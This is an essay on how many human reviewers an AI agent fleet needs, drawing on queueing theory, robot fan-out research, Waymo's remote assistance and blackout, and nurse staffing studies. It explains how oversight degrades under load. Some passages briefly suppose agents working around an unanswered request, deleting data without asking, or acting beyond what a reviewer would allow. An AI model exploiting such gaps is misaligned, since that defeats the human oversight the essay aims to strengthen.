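The example fleet generates five hours of review work every hour. Five people could keep up only if each request arrived as one of them became free. Requests arrive irregularly, so the company needs more than five people on duty. How many more depends on how irregular the requests are and how long an agent can wait for an answer.

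Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, grew out of this problem in telephone exchanges. The offered load is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each request takes. For the fleet, this is 100 × 0.05 = 5, so five people would be busy on average if no request ever had to wait. Utilisation is the offered load divided by the number of people on duty. With six reviewers it is 83 percent, so each reviewer spends 50 minutes of every hour on requests, on average.

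The standard models assume that requests arrive at random, so a request is equally likely in any minute, regardless of what happened in the minute before. The fleet averages five requests every three minutes, but under this assumption it makes eight or more in about 13 percent of three-minute stretches and two or fewer in about 12 percent. Reviewers can't use the idle time from a quiet stretch to handle requests in a later busy one.

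When there is only one reviewer, waits grow quickly as she gets busier. If review times vary in the way the basic models assume, the average wait is the review time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time she is busy. If a review takes three minutes on average, requests wait an average of 3 minutes when she is busy half the time, 12 minutes at 80 percent, 27 at 90 percent and 57 at 95 percent. Going from 80 to 95 percent adds less than a fifth to her work but makes the wait almost five times as long. A reviewer with hardly any spare time takes hours to clear the backlog from a small burst of requests, and another burst usually arrives before she has finished.

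### The Erlang C formula

For a team that shares one queue, the usual tool is Erlang C, named after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, applies it to the requests that agents pass to people. Let a be the offered load, s the number of reviewers on duty and m the average review time in minutes. The share of requests that have to wait is

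P = T ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aˢ⁻¹/(s − 1)! + T), where T = (aˢ/s!) × s/(s − a).

The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The terms are relative weights: 1 for no reviewer busy, a for one, a²/2! for two, and so on. T is the total weight of all the situations in which every reviewer is busy. For the fleet with six reviewers, T is 130.2 and the other terms add up to 91.4, so P is 130.2/(130.2 + 91.4), or 59 percent.

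The average wait over all requests, including those that don't wait, is P × m/(s − a). The share of requests that wait longer than t minutes is P × e^(−(s − a)t/m), where e is about 2.718. The costs below use the illustrative figure of 520,000 dollars a year per post.

| Reviewers on duty | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Average wait | Requests that wait over ten minutes | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
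| 6 | 83% | 59% | 1.8 minutes | 50 a day | $3.1 million |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 0.5 minutes | 1 a day | $3.6 million |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 0.2 minutes | 7 a year | $4.2 million |
| 9 | 56% | 8% | 0.06 minutes | 1 in nine years | $4.7 million |

A company with a ten-minute limit should look at the share of requests that exceed it. Six reviewers look adequate if the company considers only the average wait, but an average of 1.8 minutes can still leave 50 requests a day waiting more than ten. Besanson proposes comparing the average with an action's "reversibility window", the time within which people can still undo it without mounting cost. That comparison is useful but too lenient for the same reason.

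Six reviewers also leave little room for error in the forecast. If the fleet made 110 requests an hour instead of 100, the average wait would rise from 1.8 to 4.7 minutes. At 115 requests it would be 10.6 minutes, and at 120 the queue would keep growing. If each review took six minutes, the company would need at least 11 people to handle 100 requests an hour.

### Reviews of uneven length

Erlang C applies when review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. For one reviewer, the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula gives the average wait for any pattern of review times:

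average wait = u/(1 − u) × (1 + v)/2 × m.

Here v measures how uneven the review times are. It is their variance (the average squared distance from their mean) divided by the square of the mean. It is 0 if every review takes exactly three minutes, and 1 if review times follow an exponential distribution.

Suppose one reviewer gets 16 requests an hour and takes an average of three minutes to review each, so she is busy 80 percent of the time. If every review takes exactly three minutes, requests wait 6 minutes on average. If review times are exponentially distributed, they wait 12. If nine requests in ten take one minute and one in ten takes 21, because she has to find out what is on a storage volume, the mean review time is still three minutes, but the average wait is 30 minutes because requests that arrive during a long review have to wait for it to finish.

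In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use this formula to show how a tool that speeds up the average task can lengthen the queue. An AI draft saves time on most tasks, but the reviewer misses some errors, which return later as long repairs. They call the gap between faster tasks and slower queues the "variance wedge". In an invented case with the same 16 requests an hour, reviews average three minutes with a standard deviation of 1.5, and requests wait 7.5 minutes on average. A summary tool cuts every review to 1.5 minutes, but 2 percent of the approvals go wrong and take the reviewer an hour each to repair. Her average time per request falls to 2.7 minutes, but the average wait rises to 37 minutes.

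For several reviewers, a common approximation multiplies the Erlang C wait by the same factor, (1 + v)/2, since no exact formula of this kind exists. With the nine-in-ten pattern above, the average wait would rise from 1.8 to about 4.4 minutes with six reviewers, and from 10 to about 25 seconds with eight. A company could also send long cases to a separate specialist, so that quick requests don't queue behind them.

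### Why large teams need less slack

The tutorial *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) compares large queueing systems in which each server (here, a reviewer) has its own queue with systems in which the same number of servers share one. With separate queues, one reviewer can be idle while requests wait for another, which a shared queue prevents.

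Sharing also reduces the slack a team needs relative to its load. The number of people busy at once fluctuates around the offered load, typically by about the square root of that load. The square-root staffing rule therefore sets the number of reviewers at s = a + β√a, where a is the offered load and a higher β means fewer requests wait. Seven reviewers for a load of 5 corresponds to a β of about 0.9. For a fleet four times as large, with a load of 20, the same β gives 24 reviewers, so the slack only doubles, from two people to four. By the Erlang C formula, about 30 percent of requests would then wait, much as in the smaller fleet.

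Four companies with 200 agents and seven reviewers each would fill 28 posts. If they shared one team of 24, together they would save about 2.1 million dollars a year. Sharing a team also reduces the number of reviewers needed within one company. If the example fleet were split among five departments with 40 agents each, one reviewer per department could not keep up, and with two per department a third of requests would have to wait. With one shared team of seven, about the same share would wait and the company would fill three fewer posts, provided that the reviewers understand all five departments' work.

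The rule is a starting point for small teams and gets more accurate as they grow. With seven reviewers, 19 percent of requests would wait according to the simplest approximation that van Leeuwaarden and colleagues give, compared with 32 percent according to Erlang C. They warn that this approximation is likely to underestimate delay because it ignores what happens once a queue forms.

### Agents that stop while they wait

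Under Erlang C, requests arrive at the same rate however many are already waiting. But an agent that stops to ask can't send another request until it gets an answer, so a longer queue leaves fewer agents free to send new ones.

*Nurse Staffing in Medical Units* (de Véricourt and Jennings, 2011) models a ward with a fixed number of patients, each of whom alternates between needing a nurse and not needing one. The model is "closed" because nobody enters or leaves. In an agent fleet, the agents take the place of patients, alternating between working and waiting for a decision, and the reviewers who make the decisions take the place of nurses.

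The calculation tracks how many agents have stopped. The results below assume that an agent works for two hours on average after each decision. When ten agents have stopped, the other 190 make 95 requests an hour and six reviewers can finish 120, so the number stopped tends to fall. When two have stopped, the others make 99 requests an hour, but only two reviewers have work and they finish 40, so the number stopped tends to rise. Balancing these rates for every possible number of stopped agents gives the share of time the fleet spends with each number stopped.

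| Reviewers on duty | Average wait, Erlang C | Average wait, closed model | Agents stopped at a time | Value of an agent-hour that justifies the last reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No limit | 27 minutes | 40 | – |
| 5 | No limit | 4.9 minutes | 12 | $2 |
| 6 | 1.8 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 7 | $10 |
| 7 | 0.5 minutes | 0.4 minutes | 5.5 | $48 |
| 8 | 0.2 minutes | 0.1 minutes | 5.1 | $158 |

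The two models nearly agree when reviewers have time to spare, but they differ greatly when the team is overloaded. Under Erlang C, four reviewers would never catch up, whereas in the closed model the queue settles because a fifth of the fleet is stopped, waiting for review, and makes no new requests. A manager who looked only at the stable queue might wrongly conclude that four reviewers were enough.

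The last column compares the 59-dollar cost of an hour at a post with the agent time it frees. The fifth reviewer keeps about 28 more agents working, which covers her cost if an agent's hour is worth at least about two dollars. The eighth frees only about a third of one agent's time, so the case for adding her has to rest on deadlines, bursts of requests or the quality of decisions.

De Véricourt and Jennings measured service by the probability of excessive delay, the share of cases in which a patient waits longer than a set time. They found that a fixed nurse-to-patient ratio, as in a California law, cannot serve small and large units equally well. A fixed ratio of one reviewer for every 25 agents has the same problem. In the closed model, with 25 agents and one reviewer, 57 percent of requests would wait, and the average wait over all requests would be 3.6 minutes. With 200 agents and eight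 reviewers, about 14 percent would wait, and the average would be eight seconds. With 1,000 agents and 40 reviewers, fewer than one request in 200 would wait, and about 15 reviewers would be idle at any moment.

According to *Nurse-to-Patient Ratios in Hospital staffing*, seminar slides on the model, ratios typically understaff small units and overstaff large ones, and this inconsistency grows as the permitted share of late responses shrinks. An earlier version of the work, *Nurse-to-patient ratios in hospital staffing* (de Véricourt and Jennings, 2008), recommended the square-root rule instead. It also found that, under some definitions of good service, a large unit can manage with fewer nurses than its nominal workload implies. The fleet with four reviewers is an example, if its owner accepts half-hour waits.

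*Identifying Good Nursing Levels* (Yankovic and Green, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that includes admissions and discharges, which add to nurses' work as starting and closing down agents may add to overseers'. In the basic case, each patient needs a nurse 0.4 times an hour, for 15 minutes each time. To keep the share of delayed requests below 5 percent with beds nominally 75 percent full, a 20-bed unit needs five nurses, a 40-bed unit seven and a 60-bed unit nine. The number of beds per nurse therefore rises from four in the smallest unit to almost seven in the largest.

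In a comparison with a more detailed simulation across 216 settings, the model's staffing level missed the target in only five. The study also found that a rise of about 10 percent in patients' requests generally called for one more nurse on a 40-bed unit.

Their 60-bed unit generates about 4.5 hours of direct nursing work per hour, not counting admissions and discharges, which is close to the fleet's load of 5. Under Erlang C, the fleet would need ten reviewers rather than seven to meet the same 5 percent target. But the target came from discussions with hospital staff and the wish for a prompt response, and Yankovic and Green note that no standard exists for a safe delay. A request to tidy old files can wait longer than a patient in pain, so a company has to set its own limit based on what its agents do.

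### A duty roster for the example fleet

Seven reviewers at their desks is a reasonable plan for the fleet if its requests arrive at random all day. About a third of requests would wait, usually for a minute or two, and each reviewer would have 17 minutes an hour without a request.

The company has to schedule eight people for each shift to keep seven at their desks, because with staggered breaks one is away most of the time. At APCO's rates of leave and breaks, that requires about 37 employees and costs about $3.7 million a year. If one of the eight falls ill and nobody fills in, the team drops to six whenever somebody takes a break, and the average wait more than triples.

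A roster based on the daily average fails if the agents' work follows office hours. Suppose the fleet makes 150 requests an hour for eight hours and 75 an hour for the other 16, which still averages 100. Seven reviewers can finish only 140 an hour, so they fall behind during the busy hours and have too little to do the rest of the time. Ten reviewers during the busy hours and six at other times would keep the share of requests that wait below a third in both periods. That averages 7.3 reviewers on duty, so it costs little more than keeping seven on duty at all times.

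### When many agents ask at once

For requests to arrive at random, agents must also make them independently. Agents that run on the same model, use the same password or depend on the same cloud service can all get stuck at once, as Waymo's robotaxis did during a San Francisco blackout.

More staff are needed when requests arrive in bursts. *Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a tree that falls across a road, so that every driverless car behind the first one also needs help. The paper estimates how many remote helpers large US cities would need at the busiest hour if a tenth of cars were driverless, each needed help once in 11,000 miles and each case took ten minutes. New York would need 103 helpers with random arrivals, 111 with bursty ones and 122 with highly bursty ones. Phoenix would need 43, 47 and 54. The percentage increase is larger in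 Phoenix because bursts increase the number of spare helpers needed beyond the average workload, and spare helpers make up a larger share of a small team.

In the highly bursty case, the variance in the number of cars needing help is four times what random arrivals produce, which roughly doubles the slack. The example fleet would then need nine reviewers instead of seven. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) distinguishes bursts set off by an outside event from those in which each request makes another more likely. An agent that gets a refusal, tries a different command and asks again would produce the second kind.

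Requests that arrive at the same moment need more reviewers than the same number spread out. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2025) proves that when batches are large, the slack has to grow in direct proportion to batch size, which is much more than the square-root rule would allow. A team can therefore have low utilisation and still keep requests waiting. If the fleet's 100 hourly requests came in ten groups of ten, the load would still be 5, but only about two of the seven reviewers would typically be free when a group arrived.

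If an outage made all 200 agents send requests at once, reviewing them would take ten hours of work. Seven people would need 86 minutes to clear the requests. Clearing them in ten minutes would take 60 people, and no company would pay 60 reviewers to be on duty every night in case of an outage.

Changing how requests arrive is cheaper. Daw and colleagues applied their results to Covid-19 contact tracing in New York City and found that the city might have improved the operation by changing when cases reached the tracers. A company can stagger scheduled tasks so that they don't all start at midnight. It can also let a reviewer give one answer to 200 identical questions. At three minutes per question, this cuts ten hours of work to minutes, but a wrong answer affects the whole fleet. The reviewer should probably spend much longer than three minutes on that answer and try it on a few agents first.

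### What happens when nobody answers in time

Even a well-staffed team will miss some deadlines, so the company has to decide in advance whether the agent should proceed, give up the action or keep waiting when a request goes unanswered.

Proceeding when no reviewer answers in time is the most dangerous default because it removes review when reviewers are overloaded. If an outage made all 200 agents ask at once, seven reviewers with a ten-minute limit could decide about 23 requests. The other 177 actions would go ahead unreviewed during the outage. Besanson argues that such a default makes escalation to a person meaningless under load, and *SARC* requires the opposite. In its worked example, a purchase order of 50,000 euros or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the software denies it if no decision comes. Proceeding might be acceptable for actions that are harmless and easy to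 reverse, but such actions hardly need a request.

Stopping prevents the unreviewed action but leaves work unfinished. How much is left unfinished depends on what the ten-minute limit covers. If it covers only the wait for a reviewer, a team of seven would miss it about once a day. If it also covers the review, about 86 requests a day would expire however many people were on duty, because 3.6 percent of reviews would last longer than ten minutes, assuming exponential review times. A reviewer who took 12 minutes to investigate a suspicious deletion would find that the request had expired. The clock should therefore stop when the reviewer opens the request, and the review should have a separate limit.

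The agent also needs to know why it was stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), on the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools, notes that denying a request after a timeout avoids a stall but makes the decision for the person. In its design, no request is answered automatically while the software is running. If the user stops the agent or quits with a request open, the request lapses and the model is told that nobody refused it. An agent that mistook silence for a refusal might look for another way to reach the same goal, or drop a task the reviewer would have approved.

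Waiting for a person to reply avoids treating silence as an answer, but it may leave the agent idle all night. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests sending one reminder after a delay as a compromise. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company-wide rules on agents, lets each organisation choose whether an expired request ends the action or stays on hold, but has no option to proceed without a reply.

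A late approval can be dangerous too. Suppose an agent asks at 3:47 a.m. to delete an empty storage volume, another program starts writing to the volume at six, and a reviewer approves the deletion at nine. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) requires every held action to have a deadline and a set outcome if the deadline passes, which can never be permission to act. When an answer arrives, the software must check all the conditions again and deny the action if somebody has since withdrawn the agent's authority. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the request and resumes from the same point after approval, so the agent can't change the details. A company needs both protections, because the original command can still do harm if circumstances have changed since the request.

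*Agent-First Tool API* also lets the agent do other work while its request waits. Delays then hold up less work, but an agent can have several requests open at once, so a long queue no longer slows the arrival of new requests as it does in the closed model. Erlang C is then the safer model for deciding staffing, and with four or five reviewers the queue would keep growing.

Companies can also limit the work before requests expire. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a cap on total reviewing time, such as 100 hours a week, and shows that it limits the reviewers' load however many requests arrive. A cap protects reviewers from pressure to hurry, but the excess requests stay in the queue. The example fleet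 needs 840 hours of reviewing a week, so under a 100-hour cap most of its requests would never get an answer.

The company would therefore also have to pause agents when too few reviewers are on duty, as Zoox can do with its robotaxis. If two of the seven people at their desks had to leave, the company could run about 130 agents and pause the other 70 to keep the share of delayed requests at about a third. It would have to pause more than two-sevenths of the fleet because a smaller team needs proportionally more spare capacity.

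## How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have a simpler tool than queueing theory for estimating how many machines one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and on interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it working again:

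fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

A robot that works for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help takes up two minutes in every twelve, or a sixth of a person's attention, so one person can run six (10 ÷ 2 + 1). The "+ 1" is the robot the person is helping while the other five work. In the example fleet, each agent works for two hours on average and then needs three minutes of help, so the fan-out is 120 ÷ 3 + 1 = 41.

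A reviewer with 41 agents has no slack. Spending three minutes on each takes 123 minutes, exactly the time before the first one needs her again, so this works only if each agent stops just as she finishes with the previous one. If requests arrive at random and agents stop while they wait, the average wait is about 14 minutes, and about five of the 41 agents are stopped at any moment. If the agents do other work while they wait, they make 20.5 requests an hour and she can answer only 20, so the queue keeps growing. With seven reviewers on duty, the fleet has about 29 agents per reviewer, and the Erlang C formula gives an average wait of half a minute. The fleet has just over five agents for each of the 37 employees on the roster.

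Fan-out also measures only how much work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The problem is worse with AI agents, because an agent that deletes a database without asking has a longer neglect time than one that stops to ask. By this formula, one person can therefore run more of the dangerous agents than of the cautious ones.

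The two times are also hard to measure in advance. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it kept making progress. This overestimated it, because users redirected robots early when they saw them heading for a dead end, and often gave a robot only a short task because they didn't trust it with a long one.

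Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. They expect choosing and recalling to take longer as the number of robots grows. If recalling an agent's task added one minute to each review in the example fleet, the fan-out would fall from 41 to 31.

### Delays that nobody notices

A machine may need help for some time before its operator gets to it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this delay to the formula:

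fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

Waiting time includes the time a machine queues while the operator helps another machine. It also includes any time a machine needs help but the operator hasn't realised, called a loss of situation awareness.

They tested the idea on 12 people, nine of whom had some piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. After up to two hours of training, they completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Each participant used one of four versions of the software. The simplest showed the schedule as a table, and the second showed it as a coloured timeline. The third also flagged busy periods and suggested changes, and the fourth armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

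Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by 36 percent with automatic firing and by up to 67 percent with other versions of the software. The version with suggestions backfired because its users became absorbed in fixing the busy periods it predicted and lost track of the drones.

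Only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. Cuts of the same size would reduce the example fleet's fan-out from 41 to between 14 and 26. But reviewing requests is a different job from directing an attack, and those numbers are no basis for a budget.

The distinction between the two kinds of waiting is more useful. When an agent sends a request, software can queue it and alert a reviewer, but she has to notice for herself when an agent gets stuck or goes wrong without asking. Suppose each agent in the example fleet got stuck silently every two hours, and a reviewer took ten minutes on average to notice. The corrected fan-out would be 120 ÷ 13 + 1, or about 10. She might be idle for most of those ten minutes, so hiring a second reviewer would help less than software that alerts her to stuck agents.

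Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the example fleet, seven reviewers would be busy 71 percent of the time, and six would be busy 83 percent of the time. The threshold may be different for people who read agents' requests, but it is another reason to doubt that six reviewers would be enough.

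When several machines need help at once, the order in which the operator attends to them also matters. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) studied how software could direct an operator to the right task at the right time. For AI agents, a simple version would put a request to delete customer data, or one with an imminent deadline, ahead of a request to tidy old files.

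### Waymo's 43 cars per assistant

Robotaxis are the best-documented large case. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the roughly 70 remote assistants on duty in February 2026 supported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The example fleet's fan-out of 41 is close to this only by coincidence.

The 3,000 vehicles include those that are parked, charging or under repair. Waymo's cars drove just over four million miles a week. Assuming they averaged 15 miles an hour while in service, about 1,600 were in service at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant. This ratio would be higher on a Saturday evening and lower before dawn, unless Waymo adjusts its staffing to match.

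Waymo's assistants also don't watch the cars. They respond when a car requests help, and the car can reject their advice. Waymo says its assistants aren't comparable to aircraft dispatchers, because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish. A company that wanted people to watch its agents and step in without a request therefore couldn't copy Waymo's ratio. The 70 include the emergency team, so fewer than 70 are available for ordinary requests.

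The assistants' workload depends on how often the cars request help. Waymo hasn't disclosed that rate, but its staffing sets an upper limit on it. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles the cars drive. If each request took a minute and the assistants never paused, they could handle at most one request every six miles or so. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues assumed one request every 11,000 miles in their staffing estimates. At that rate, each assistant would get a request about every 32 hours, and Waymo would be unlikely to keep 70 people on duty for so few requests. The true rate is probably between these two, which differ by a factor of almost 2,000.

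*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says he asked seven autonomous vehicle companies how often their vehicles need remote assistance, and all of them refused to give a number. Aurora said only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility called its figures proprietary and potentially misleading. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote sessions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. That suggests its cars have become better at getting round obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of sessions fell.

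The investigation also found differences that a ratio does not show. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to ten miles an hour, which presumably takes them longer than answering a question. Waymo requires its overseas assistants to hold a local driver's licence but not an American one. The average one-way delay between car and assistant ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300 across the companies. No federal standard covers remote driving, licensing or delay.

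All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. Answering more cars per hour is therefore an improvement only if the answers stay correct, and none of the published ratios includes an error rate. *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026) reported that Markey urged federal safety officials in March to investigate.

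The figure of 43 is also getting old. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas with commercial Waymo service by September and notes that the company keeps its exact fleet sizes secret. In February, Waymo provided just over 400,000 rides a week in total. By September, it provided about 357,000 a week in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Without a newer staffing figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the ratio has risen or fallen.

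Few other operators have published a ratio. Human Progress, a website enthusiastic about Waymo's figures, reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed the rule. At that ratio, the example fleet would need 67 people on duty instead of seven, which would cost about $35 million a year. The Chinese rule was partly meant to protect taxi drivers' jobs, so it is weak evidence of how many operators are needed for safety.

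### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits at the junction until somebody answers.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator, some traffic signals were dark from noon, and for several hours the cars crossed those junctions without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

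Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The filing also lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. Not all were at dark signals, and in more than 96 percent of them the car drove on by itself. Only 829 Waymo cars entered the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

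SFCTA reports that the stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to testimony reported in The Voice SF. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road.

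Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. A company that runs agents should therefore keep a separate line, with its own staff, for people who need to report an emergency or stop an agent, so that the agents' routine questions don't block those calls.

None of this was predictable from the ratio of cars to assistants. Dividing the 829 cars by the 70 assistants Waymo reported in February gives only 12 cars each, far below the fleet's average of 43, although the assistants were also serving other cities. The total workload may not have been excessive either. Waymo hasn't published the number of confirmation requests, but if every one of the 7,000 crossings had triggered a request that took a minute to answer, the requests would have kept about 11 people busy when spread evenly over 11 hours. If half of the requests had come in the hour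 after 5 p.m., answering them would have taken 58 people in that hour, on top of the assistants' usual work.

Using an average ratio assumes that only a few cars need help at a time, but the blackout led hundreds to request it at once. It may also have set off a feedback loop. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays spiral beyond what a shortage of assistants would cause. In the closed queueing model, a waiting agent sends no new requests, which limits the queue. But a car waiting in a junction can hold up other cars, which then send requests of their own. An agent that locks a database while it waits for approval could do the same to other agents.

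Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's explanation partly supports him. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. Checks that staff can easily handle for a few dozen cars can overwhelm them when hundreds of cars need checking at once. Missy Cummings, who led the drone experiments, said the outage showed that remote assistance needs to be regulated, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

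Most of the changes Waymo described afterwards reduce the number of requests or help it react sooner. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can mark a region as blacked out, and a Waymo director explains in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) that cars there then don't need to contact an assistant at dark lights. The company also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a way to rank problems by urgency. At the city's hearing in March, it declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

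Letting cars proceed without asking a human is much cheaper than hiring enough people for the worst hour of the year, and it was probably the right fix for the blackout. But cars now cross junctions with failed traffic lights without the human check that Waymo once thought prudent. How much this reduces safety depends on how often assistants used to tell a car to wait, and Waymo gave the regulator no figure for this.

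The fix also works only for the problem it was written for. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, and ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Lurie then asked the state for stricter rules during major events and emergencies. The July gridlock suggests that a company needs a general plan for surges, including a way to stop or withdraw machines within minutes. It doesn't show that the December changes failed, because holiday crowds are different from a blackout.

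### Several coding agents at once

The fan-out formula gives very different results for coding agents depending on how much of their output a person reads. Claude Code's median turn lasts 45 seconds. If a programmer spends a minute reading the result of such a turn, her fan-out is 1.75, so a second agent would sometimes be idle while it waited for her.

Suppose an agent works for 45 minutes at a time. If a programmer spends ten minutes reading the output of each turn, her fan-out, the number of agents she can supervise at once, is 5.5. If she spends one minute, it is 46, though the agent is no more capable. Anyone who reports running dozens of coding agents at once therefore either has agents that work for many hours at a stretch or skims their output.

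These numbers are only calculations from logs of ordinary use, which can't show how a person's judgement changes as she supervises more agents. Measuring that would take an experiment in which the same people supervise different numbers of agents on comparable tasks, some with planted dangers.

### What lets one person supervise more agents

The formula shows how much each change in the work affects fan-out. The last column below multiplies fan-out by 0.7 so that the reviewer is busy at most 70 percent of the time.

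| Change to the example fleet | Fan-out | Agents per person at 70 percent busy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 29 |
| Agents ask every four hours instead of every two | 81 | 57 |
| Each review takes six minutes instead of three | 21 | 15 |
| Recalling the agent's task adds a minute to each review | 31 | 22 |
| The reviewer also checks each agent for a minute every half hour | 20 | 14 |

Checking each agent for one minute every half hour halves the number of agents one person can supervise, and it would still miss a deletion that takes nine seconds. Software that detects unusual behaviour and alerts the reviewer saves most of this checking time, provided it detects the behaviour that needs review.

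Having agents ask less often has the largest effect in the table, but the benefit depends on why they ask less. A more capable agent may correctly settle harmless questions by itself, while one with looser permissions may take actions that a reviewer would have refused.

One person can also supervise more agents if the agents resemble each other. Olsen and Goodrich note that a person with several robots has to remember the state and abilities of each, so memory limits how many she can handle. A reviewer whose 29 agents all do the same kind of database maintenance needs less time to understand each request than one who moves between payroll, customer emails and server repairs. But similar agents are more likely to fail together, so a company that groups them this way needs a plan for handling many failures at once.

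The state of a machine while it waits also matters. A truck that has pulled off the freeway can wait for half an hour without harming anyone, but a robotaxi in a junction can't. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. Before it waits, an AI agent should finish or undo its current change and release any files or databases that other programs need. Reviewers can then take longer over difficult requests, and having more agents per person does less damage when the queue grows.

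A company can find its own limit with a method that Olsen and Goodrich suggest for robots, which is to give one person more robots until the total work done stops rising. With AI agents, the company should stop before output levels off, because a tired reviewer who approves everything keeps the agents working, and output can keep rising after she starts to catch a smaller share of their errors.

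## What do nurse-to-patient ratios show?

Hospitals had to decide how many cases one person can watch long before companies deployed AI agents, and they keep better records of the results than those companies do. A ward nurse looks after several patients at once, day or night, and part of her job is to notice any who are getting worse. Some patients die when nurses notice too late, and researchers have compared deaths with nurses' workloads across hundreds of thousands of patients.

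Aiken, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction*, describe registered nurses as an "around-the-clock surveillance system". They asked 10,184 nurses in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals how many patients they had on their last shift, and compared each hospital's average with the records of 232,342 surgical patients. For each additional patient per nurse, the odds of dying within 30 days of admission were 7 percent higher. Because only 2 percent of the patients died, the risk of death was higher by almost the same percentage. They estimate that moving every hospital from four patients per nurse to eight would add five deaths per 1,000 patients.

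Aiken and colleagues also measured "failure to rescue", which means death after a complication such as shock or pneumonia. This is the nearest hospital measure to a catch rate, because staff had something to notice and a chance to act. The odds again rose by 7 percent for each additional patient per nurse, but this is hardly independent evidence, because the study assumed that everyone who died had had a complication, so both results rest on the same 4,535 deaths. Failure to rescue also includes deaths where a nurse raised the alarm at once, so it doesn't only measure missed problems.

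*Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2014) repeated the earlier analysis with 422,730 surgical patients in 300 hospitals. Average workloads ranged from 3.4 patients per nurse in one Norwegian hospital to 17.9 in a Spanish one. Each extra patient per nurse was again associated with 7 percent higher odds of death. The odds were 7 percent lower where the share of nurses with a bachelor's degree was ten percentage points higher.

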